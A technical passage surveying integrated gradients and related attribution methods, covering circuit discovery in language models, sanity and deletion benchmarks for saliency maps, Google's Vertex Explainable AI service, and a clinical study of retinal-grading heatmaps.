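Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that total conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. As the input moves along its straight line, the layer's activations trace a usually curved path. To compute conductance, a program can record the activations at each step, multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, and add up the results. This needs only ordinary gradient code, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues' implementation was so slow that they limited one test to 100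 images.

In that test, they switched off filters in GoogLeNet one at a time, where a filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The fall in the class score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. On a text classifier that detects positive and negative reviews, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.99. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the higher figures partly an artefact, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. That is fair, but conductance also need not equal the fall from removing a filter, because it measures the filter's share of the rise in the class score from the black image to the photograph.

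Conductance did better at choosing useful sets of filters. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters out of 5,484 changed the predicted class. Simple classifiers trained on only the five filters with the highest conductance had an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 57% when the filters were chosen by gradient times activation.

In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje reported less encouraging results on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' attributions. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients, 255.3 for the gradient times the difference in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT.

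### Neurons behind one region of a map

If a map highlights a dog's ear, a user may want to know which neurons produced that part of it. In the table above, the column for $x_2$ answers this question for a region of one feature. For a region $R$ with many pixels, the neuron's contribution is the sum

$$\sum_{i \in R}\mathrm{Cond}_i^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\left[\sum_{i \in R}(x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right]d\alpha$$

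The term in brackets is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes when only the pixels in $R$ move towards their final values. Changing those pixels slightly and running the network again gives an estimate for every neuron in the layer at once. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues introduced an efficient method for finding the neurons associated with a chosen region and reported experiments that support it, in the same paper that corrected the uniqueness theorem.

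### Changing the coordinates of a layer

A layer's activations form a vector, and the neurons are only one of many possible sets of axes for describing it. *Interpretability*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases an axiom on this. If someone rotates the axes so that the activation vector lies along the first one, the first coordinate should get all the credit, because the others are zero. The post argues that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance.

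The proof uses a function shaped like a ridge. Let $u$ be the position along the line from the baseline to the activation vector, and $v$ the distance from that line. The function

$$F(u, v) = u\,e^{-kv^2}$$

rises along the line and falls away on both sides. If a path raises one neuron before another, it leaves the line and later returns, so $v$ starts and ends at zero but is nonzero in between. The coordinate $u$ then gets $\int e^{-kv^2}du$, which is less than the full rise, and $v$ gets the rest. Only the straight line gives $v$ nothing.

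The argument has gaps. It relies on Friedman's theorem, which requires non-decreasing positivity when functions can decrease, and it assumes that the path stays fixed when the axes rotate. Recomputing the Shapley value in the new axes gives no credit to a coordinate that is zero in both the baseline and the activation vector, so the axiom as worded does not rule out the Shapley value.

In some layers, some axes are more natural than others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special role.

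In the comments, one reader saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy completeness. The reply was that numbers hardly count as attributions if they don't add up to a fixed total. Another reader asked whether it would be faster to set a unit to its baseline and rerun the network. It would be faster for one pair of units, but covering all pairs between two layers of $d$ units takes about $d^2$ runs, while integrated gradients takes about $d$ backward passes per step.

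Another concern was that averaging over many inputs can hide mechanisms that matter in only a few cases. The reply was that a single input gives a trivial answer, because all the credit goes to the direction of the activation vector itself. This result follows from the axiom, so researchers cannot use the axiom to decide which axes are worth studying.

### Estimating what happens when a component changes

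Researchers who study language models often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces one behaviour. The standard test is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", and on "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation copied from the second run, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" falls.

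Attributing to units inside the network avoids two difficulties of pixel maps. The baseline is usually a unit's activation on a contrasting prompt, so researchers don't have to choose a blank input. They can also check an estimate by replacing the activation with its baseline value and measuring the effect on the output.

Patching every connection is slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 32,491 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the two activations. This is gradient times input with a different baseline, so it also fails under saturation.

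Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the version for connections, edge attribution patching (EAP), with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run both prompts and record every component's output, $z_u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ on the contrasting one.
2. Blend the word embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$, in $m$ steps. At each blend, calculate the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of every component.
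3. Score the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the average gradient at $v$'s input, $h_v$:

$$\mathrm{score}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\bigl(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial h_v}$$

4. Starting from the output, repeatedly add the connection with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit.
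5. Give all other connections their activations from the contrasting prompt, and check whether the behaviour survives.

Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in output at that step, but this formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change, so its scores need not satisfy completeness.

With five steps, EAP-IG found circuits that preserved GPT-2 small's behaviour at least as well as EAP's on all six tasks. Its scores correlated with the real patching effects at above 0.8, higher than EAP's on every task. But its estimates of the effects' sizes were not consistently closer to the real values, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

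Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only the gradients at the two original prompts. This did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement, so most of EAP-IG's gain may come from using the gradients at both prompts.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits made of smaller units. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The paper calls these directions features, although they are not parts of the input. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

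For a unit with activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting prompt, the estimated effect on the model's preference $M$ is $a' - a$ times the average gradient of $M$ at ten points between the two values. The calculation handles one layer at a time, covering all its units together, so the amount of computation grows with the model's depth. The team keeps units with large estimated effects. It then scores the connection between two units by multiplying the plain gradients along it by the change in the earlier unit, and subtracts any effect that passes through units in between.

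Marks and colleagues used 30 sentences to compare the estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was much closer. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half.

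The team also used a circuit to improve a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, gender always matched profession. After a person removed the units in the classifier's circuit that seemed to concern gender, its accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%.

### Moving one component or many

Suppose a model's preference equals $a_1a_2$, where both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Replacing either activation alone with its value on the contrasting prompt lowers the preference from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Integrated gradients, which moves both activations together, gives each one 0.5. No method could match both effects and satisfy completeness, because the effects add up to 2 and the total change is only 1. The LessWrong commenter's doubts about completeness are therefore somewhat justified in this setting.

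Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, therefore distinguish two versions of the method, one that moves a single component at a time and one that moves many together. When a single component moves, its integrated gradients sum exactly to the patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But each component then needs its own gradient calculations. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Ten steps for each head would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a whole task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. Patching every head directly would take only about 1,024 forward passes per prompt. The exact version is therefore slower than direct patching, and integrated gradients saves time only when many components move together.

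Zhang and Wang measured the error of the one-at-a-time version on smaller models. They also tested a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
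|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1 | 33.0 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 |

On a task that required choosing a name, the error of integrated gradients for Pythia-410M was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35, although in theory it should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Too few steps therefore cannot fully explain the error. The calculation and the intervention may have measured slightly different things.

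### Comparisons on larger language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit methods, measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. EAP-IG had the best average score over four language models, but EAP would be slightly ahead of it without one case, choosing a name with Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15.

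Actually patching each connection scored 0.49 in the same case. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. They also note that the effects of patching connections separately may not predict the effect of patching many at once, which is what a circuit test measures. Accurate estimates of the separate effects therefore do not guarantee a good circuit.

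*EAP-GP* (2025) proposes a variant meant to reduce saturation further. With 0.8% of the connections kept, the variant scored 83% on naming a country's capital, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 44% for EAP. On subject-verb agreement, EAP-IG scored slightly higher when the circuit kept at least 2% of the connections.

Relevance patching is a stronger competitor. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle (2025) introduced it in *RelP*, using the propagation rules of LRP, and it needs only one backward pass. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The circuits it found were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients.

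Arora and colleagues then compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Relevance patching did better in almost all settings, although integrated gradients used ten backward passes. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. Relevance patching was also the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark.

LRP breaks implementation invariance, but that matters less here because a circuit is meant to describe how one particular network works, and because researchers can test competing estimates by intervening in that network.

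## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

An attribution map of the input is harder to check than an estimate about an internal unit, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned empirical tests in 2017 because they could not tell whether a bad result was the fault of the attribution method or the model. Others have since tried randomizing the network's weights, shifting its input, removing features, and training networks on problems where the relevant features are known.

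### Randomized networks

If an attribution map describes what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should produce a different map. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They reported that the maps hardly changed. For integrated gradients on MNIST handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed close to 1, the value for identical rankings.

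Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that two choices in the analysis had caused the similarity. The first concerned black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and, with a black baseline, get zero attribution whatever the network does. These shared zeros raise the correlation. Two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in just half of their positions. The second was to compare absolute values, which treats a pixel as unchanged when only the sign of its attribution changes.

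When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. They traced the remaining correlation to the formula, which multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a bright pixel tends to get a large attribution even if the gradient is random. Multiplying the digit images by random numbers gave nearly the same correlation, 0.42.

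The reply shows that the numbers produced by integrated gradients depend on the network's weights. Its argument that the display makes the pictures similar is less convincing, since the remaining 0.4 comes from the method itself. Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method and 50 digit images, and wrote that they were not showing attributions to be trustworthy. They agreed that the display needed more work, because people look at the picture, not the numbers.

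The full version of the study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reports correlations with and without signs and adds ImageNet photographs. The integrated gradients map of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, although the signed correlation had dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top ones. Photographs have far fewer black pixels than digits, so black pixels cannot explain much of the resemblance to the original map.

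Plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should when the network was randomized, but guided backpropagation did not. On an X-ray of a hand, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks on the result until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a 3 looks like, and it does no better than guessing on new images. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially. The integrated gradients maps changed mainly in the signs of the attributions, and the digit still stood out, so an analyst who saw only the map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

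A linear model shows why SmoothGrad and integrated gradients behave differently. If its weights are random, the gradient is pure noise, and so is SmoothGrad's average of it. Integrated gradients multiplies that noise by the image, which gives a noisy copy of the image.

Even SmoothGrad's map of the bird keeps some of the image when the weights are randomized, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it looks something like the output of a noisy edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has one convolution layer followed by ReLUs. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on, and that pattern changes at an edge in the image, even if the weights are random.

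A map that doesn't depend on the model's weights can't help anyone debug them, so failing the randomization test is serious. But passing proves little, since a method that output the weights in scrambled order would also pass. Kapishnikov and colleagues accept that integrated gradients did not convincingly pass the visual version of the test, and say that XRAI does. However, XRAI's segments come from the colours of the photograph, so some of its structure must also survive randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the test, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as plain gradients.

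### Shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, left the weights alone and changed how the input encodes the image. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the constant term $b$ in each first-layer neuron to compensate:

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

The two networks give the same output and have the same gradients for corresponding images, so the team argued that their attributions should match too. The team called this requirement input invariance. In their main test, one network took images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took them with values from −1 to 0.

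Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image and failed when it was a list of zeros.

Suppose a model takes one pixel and computes $f(x) = 2x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a baseline of 0, a pixel of 0.8 gets an attribution of 1.6. In the shifted encoding, black is −1 and white is 0, so the same pixel is −0.2. The model becomes $f(x) = 2x + 2$, and its output is still 1.6. A baseline of 0 is now white and gives the pixel an attribution of −0.4, while the black baseline of −1 still gives 1.6.

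A black baseline does not always keep an added picture out of an integrated gradients map. Adding a picture of checkered boxes to every digit made the boxes appear in the maps for every baseline tested. Another shift, made from a hand-drawn cat, was designed to make the cat appear in a map that multiplies the gradient by the input.

These failures come from shifting the input without shifting the baseline. If the baseline receives the same checkered boxes as the input, the difference between the two and the gradients along the line between them stay the same, so the attributions do not change. Integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, which covers this case. The problem can still arise in practice, because a developer who sets the baseline to zero may not know which colour zero represents after preprocessing. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, which fixes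 the simple shift but not every transformation.

SmoothGrad passes the test if the method it averages does. It passes with plain gradients and fails with integrated gradients that use a baseline of zeros. The test can detect a badly specified baseline, but passing it doesn't make a method good, because plain gradients pass even though they assign zero attribution to a saturated feature.

### Deletion and retraining

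Deletion tests replace the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, while insertion tests and performance information curves restore them. All three give the network images unlike any in its training data.

Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy by destroying information or by making the images unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the second effect matters. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

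Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network for every test:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

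The table gives the accuracy on two of the three datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), after removing 90% of the pixels. Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy map before averaging them.

| Ranking method | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
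| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Random order | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Squared SmoothGrad with IG | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation | 5.2% | 25.0% |

Integrated gradients does worse than a random order at ranking pixels, and ordinary SmoothGrad is worse still. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy is 68.20% after removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest, compared with 63.53% after removing pixels at random.

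This is partly because the benchmark removes the most positive pixels first and the most negative ones last, although the negative ones may be just as informative. Squaring a single map, which ranks pixels by size alone, moved the basic methods slightly ahead of the random order. Squaring and averaging together did far better than either alone, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. They noticed that the successful maps removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. A new network can often guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours.

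Two later studies ran ROAR on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and integrated gradients did poorly there too. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) remarks that the method satisfies completeness and sensitivity but is still bad at finding the pixels that matter.

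ROAR has its own weakness because it never tests the network whose attributions it ranks. Hooker and colleagues use artificial data with 16 features, only four of which are informative about the label, to show the value of retraining. They remove the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy drops quickly without retraining, as if the order were good, but with retraining it holds until all 12 are gone.

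But the original model did use the other 12 features. The data formula adds the same random disturbance to all 16 features in varying amounts, so a linear model gives weight to the uninformative ones to subtract the disturbance from the informative ones. The deletion test correctly detected that the model relied on the uninformative features, and ROAR correctly detected that a new model did not need them.

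Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway. Song and colleagues traced this to a bias toward blurry maps, which they also found in ROAD, a variant of the benchmark. There was a hint of this bias in the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, where smoothing the maps from the team's own method raised its score to about the level of GradCAM's.

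### What replaces the removed pixels

The result of a deletion test without retraining depends heavily on the replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 network with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 replacements, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, and it was just as unstable for a vision transformer, which has a different design.

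Even in a linear model, the best ranking of features depends on how the test changes the input. Suppose $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixel values, and the input is (0.9, 0.2). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 0.9, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.6, so a good ranking puts $x_1$ first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros does this, because its attributions are 0.9 and 0.6. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$, so a good ranking puts $x_2$ first, as plain gradients and SmoothGrad do.

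Picard and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. Replacing pixels with zeros makes integrated gradients and gradient times input optimal, while adding noise makes plain gradients and SmoothGrad optimal. The second proof has a sign error. Its noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens pixels on average. The score then falls fastest if the test starts with the most negative weights, which reverses the gradient's order. Noise that darkens pixels gives the stated result. With either kind of noise, the best order depends on the weights and not the pixel values, so the main point still holds.

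Insertion tests gave more stable rankings than deletion tests for ResNet-50, but the stability came from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training data, so the test mostly rewards methods that quickly restore something recognisable. Most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images.

No existing replacement solved the problem. Those that removed more information also made the images stranger, and the network assigned a class with high confidence to most images made entirely of replacement pixels. Realistic replacements can also fail. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, a generator will replace the snow with more snow, which leaves the evidence in the image. Picard and colleagues propose building a separate replacement image for each network, so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. This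 improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the images from becoming strange, but different networks are no longer tested with the same replacement.

### Planted rules

Researchers can test attributions without replacing pixels by training a network on a problem whose answer they have chosen. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues made up 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to a protein, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl". They labelled real molecules by each rule and trained two kinds of network on the labels.

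Nearly all the networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. The team checked whether integrated gradients gave larger attributions to the atoms named in the rule than to the others. Their score is 1 when all the named atoms rank above all the others and 0.5 when the ranking is random. The score was 1.0 for the rule "contains naphthalene". For "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl", it was only 0.7 for one network and 0.6 for the other.

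Either integrated gradients had given wrong attributions or the networks had not learned the rules. To find out which, the team altered atoms that had received misplaced attributions while keeping the molecule consistent with the rule. One network's predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20 for one molecule, and from 0.97 to 0.018 for another under a different rule. For every rule that lacked a high attribution score, the team found at least one molecule whose prediction could be broken this way. They concluded that the attributions were more trustworthy than the accuracy figures.

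The maps led the team to errors that ordinary testing had missed, which is some of the best evidence for integrated gradients. It doesn't show that every misplaced attribution accurately reflected the model. The team picked the alterations by hand and did not check how often equally small changes to other atoms would also have caused wrong predictions.

*WOMBAT* (2026) uses a molecular model whose workings are fully known, so there is no doubt about what the network learned. Integrated gradients fails on some examples of the planted patterns, and training can't be the cause. For one molecule, the benchmark traces the error to an atom outside the pattern. On the later part of the line from the baseline to the molecule, a small change to that atom passes through the network's units to the output. The points on that line are partial molecules that could not exist, so the model can respond there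 to an atom that plays no part in the pattern.

### Spurious features nobody knows about

A planted feature can also test whether maps expose a defect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, one class always came with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The team counted a network as defective if adding the planted feature to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

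The study compared maps from defective and normal networks for four methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The maps could confirm the problem if the user already suspected a tag or stripes and looked at images that contained them. They were less effective for the blur, which is spread over the background and has no shape to notice. They also raised false alarms, because a normal network's map could highlight a signal that the network ignored.

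The maps could not reliably distinguish a defective network from a normal one on images without the signal. This is partly unavoidable, because an attribution describes one input and cannot highlight a signal that the input doesn't contain. The limitation still matters to an engineer who doesn't know what to look for and may never examine an image that contains the signal.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a dog classifier was ready for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw another kind of explanation, and some saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only a method that tests for concepts named in advance helped, and only when the signals were visible.

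*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some types may reveal spurious features the user does not know about.

### A system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests attributions on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. Because the system's equations are known, the exact derivatives of the true forecast are also known. The study puts these derivatives into the formula for each family of methods, which gives one reference for plain gradients, another for gradient times input and LRP, and a third for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

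Each family agreed best with its own reference. With one LRP rule excluded, attribution sizes correlated with the reference values at 0.86 to 0.99 for matching pairs and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched ones. Integrated gradients would therefore appear to fail if judged by the derivative at the input, even though it computed its own quantity well. Users cannot use this test to decide which quantity they need, because the reference for integrated gradients assumes the integrated gradients formula.

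The references describe the physical system, not the network, so a mismatch may also mean that the network learned the wrong dynamics. The study found signs of this. Agreement tended to be worst on the two lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well.

### Why the rankings differ

Guided backpropagation fails the randomization test, but its squared and averaged version gave the best ranking in the Birdsnap column of the ROAR table. These results are compatible because the randomization test measures whether a map depends on one network's weights, while ROAR measures whether the pixels the map ranks highly are useful to a new network. A map that traces a bird's outline can mark useful pixels even if it doesn't depend on the original network's weights.

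Integrated gradients looks best in the randomization test when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, but it does better in ROAR when the ranking ignores them. A developer who reports only one of these results can make the method look sound or useless.

Sarpong and Commey report that different benchmarks give incompatible results about which attribution method is most faithful, and they link many of these conflicts to the choice of reference, path and perturbation. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

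Which test is useful depends on how the attributions will be used. An engineer debugging a network needs an attribution map that changes when the network's weights change, and can confirm a suspicion by altering the highlighted feature, as McCloskey and colleagues did. A laboratory deciding which measurements to stop collecting will train a new model anyway, so retraining is the right check. None of these tests directly measures whether attributions help a rejected loan applicant find recourse.

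## Attributions in products and in clinical reading studies

Most of the tests described so far measure how well attributions match a network, and few involve people who need attributions for their work. Google has offered attributions to its cloud customers, and doctors and app designers have tried them on realistic tasks.

### Google Cloud's explanation service

Vertex Explainable AI, part of Google's cloud platform, returns attributions with a model's predictions. It offers integrated gradients, XRAI and sampled Shapley, which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random feature orders. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends sampled Shapley for models without usable gradients, such as ensembles that combine decision trees with neural networks. It recommends integrated gradients for networks with many features and for low-contrast images such as X-rays,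 and XRAI for photographs that contain several objects.

Google Cloud uses a baseline of all zeros (black for an image) unless the customer specifies another. Customers can approximate the integral with 1 to 100 steps, and Google Cloud suggests 50 if they are unsure. For sampled Shapley, they can use up to 50 feature orders, and Google Cloud suggests 25. They can also add SmoothGrad to integrated gradients or XRAI.

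The limit of 100 steps may be too low for highly nonlinear models, such as the translation network in the 2017 paper. Google's service places its points by Gaussian quadrature, which may be more accurate than spacing the same number of points evenly.

Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* advises customers to choose a baseline that suits their question, because attributions may change significantly with the baseline. For images, it suggests using a black and a white baseline together. It warns that a single attribution may not reflect a model's overall behaviour, and that attributions alone cannot establish whether a model is fair or of good quality. According to the introduction, attributions do not always show whether a problem comes from the model or its training data.

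These warnings are sound, but other parts of the documentation are misleading. Google Cloud describes all three methods as approximations of the Shapley value and tells customers to add steps for a closer approximation. Adding steps brings integrated gradients closer to the exact integral, which can be far from the Shapley value, as in the glove example. Google Cloud also says the last step of integrated gradients is to multiply the averaged gradients by the original input, which is correct only when the baseline is zero.

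Customers also read that an attribution shows whether the model is using a feature. This is not true for black pixels with the default baseline. That is a problem for X-rays, although Google Cloud calls integrated gradients ideal for them. The default display outlines only areas with high positive attributions, so users do not see evidence against a prediction.

Google Cloud deprecated the service on March 16, 2026 and stopped adding features to it. Customers can keep using it until March 16, 2027, when Google will shut it down.

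### Open-source libraries

Developers can also run attribution methods themselves. Google's open-source saliency library includes Blur IG, and Captum provides integrated gradients and many other methods for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks.

Captum also defaults to a baseline of zeros, which may represent grey instead of black in a preprocessed image. It returns the completeness gap along with the attributions on request.

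### What a heatmap might do for its user

Doctors usually see attributions as a heatmap, a saliency map laid over the scan in colour. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, clinicians who get a diagnostic model's predictions without explanations may distrust the model and not use it, or they may trust it too much. *Attribution in Scale and Space* suggests that when a doctor and a network disagree, attributions could help by explaining the network's prediction, which could make diagnoses more accurate.

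Studies of heatmaps measure whether users like them or feel more confident with them, make better decisions, or notice when the model is wrong. One of these benefits can occur without the others. For example, a doctor who copies a good model will make better decisions without noticing any of its errors.

### Retinal grading with and without heatmaps

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested integrated gradients with ten ophthalmologists: five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and a retina fellow. The ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on a five-grade scale of diabetic retinopathy. They worked with no assistance, with a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades, or with both the bar chart and a heatmap. The team compared their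 grades with reference grades from a panel of specialists.

The table shows how often the readers detected moderate or worse retinopathy and how often they correctly ruled it out, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Model's grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Model's grades and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

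Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised the true positive rate by 1.2 percentage points and lowered the true negative rate by 0.6. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had moderate or worse disease, this would mean about one more case found and five more false alarms. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish either effect.

The team also measured how often readers chose the exact grade. Showing grades with heatmaps improved this accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without it (p = 0.006). *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the reduction as readers overcalling healthy eyes, and notes that it faded as they learned to use the heatmaps. Readers may have overcalled because every heatmap has a brightest spot, and if the display scales its colours to that spot, a healthy eye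 will seem to have something suspicious in it.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the study, is based on nine readers and 1,804 images. For patients with disease, readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heatmaps. The model alone scored 57.5%. Each of the readers' figures has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the gain from the heatmaps is uncertain.

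According to the same summary, the heatmaps did help when a patient had some retinopathy and the model was unsure, when the image quality was poor, and when severe disease came with signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. In most cases, both versions of the study found heatmaps with grades only as effective as grades alone.

Both kinds of assistance made readers more confident and slower. Reading times fell during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the delay. The rise in confidence is weak evidence of the heatmaps' value, since accuracy on healthy eyes fell.

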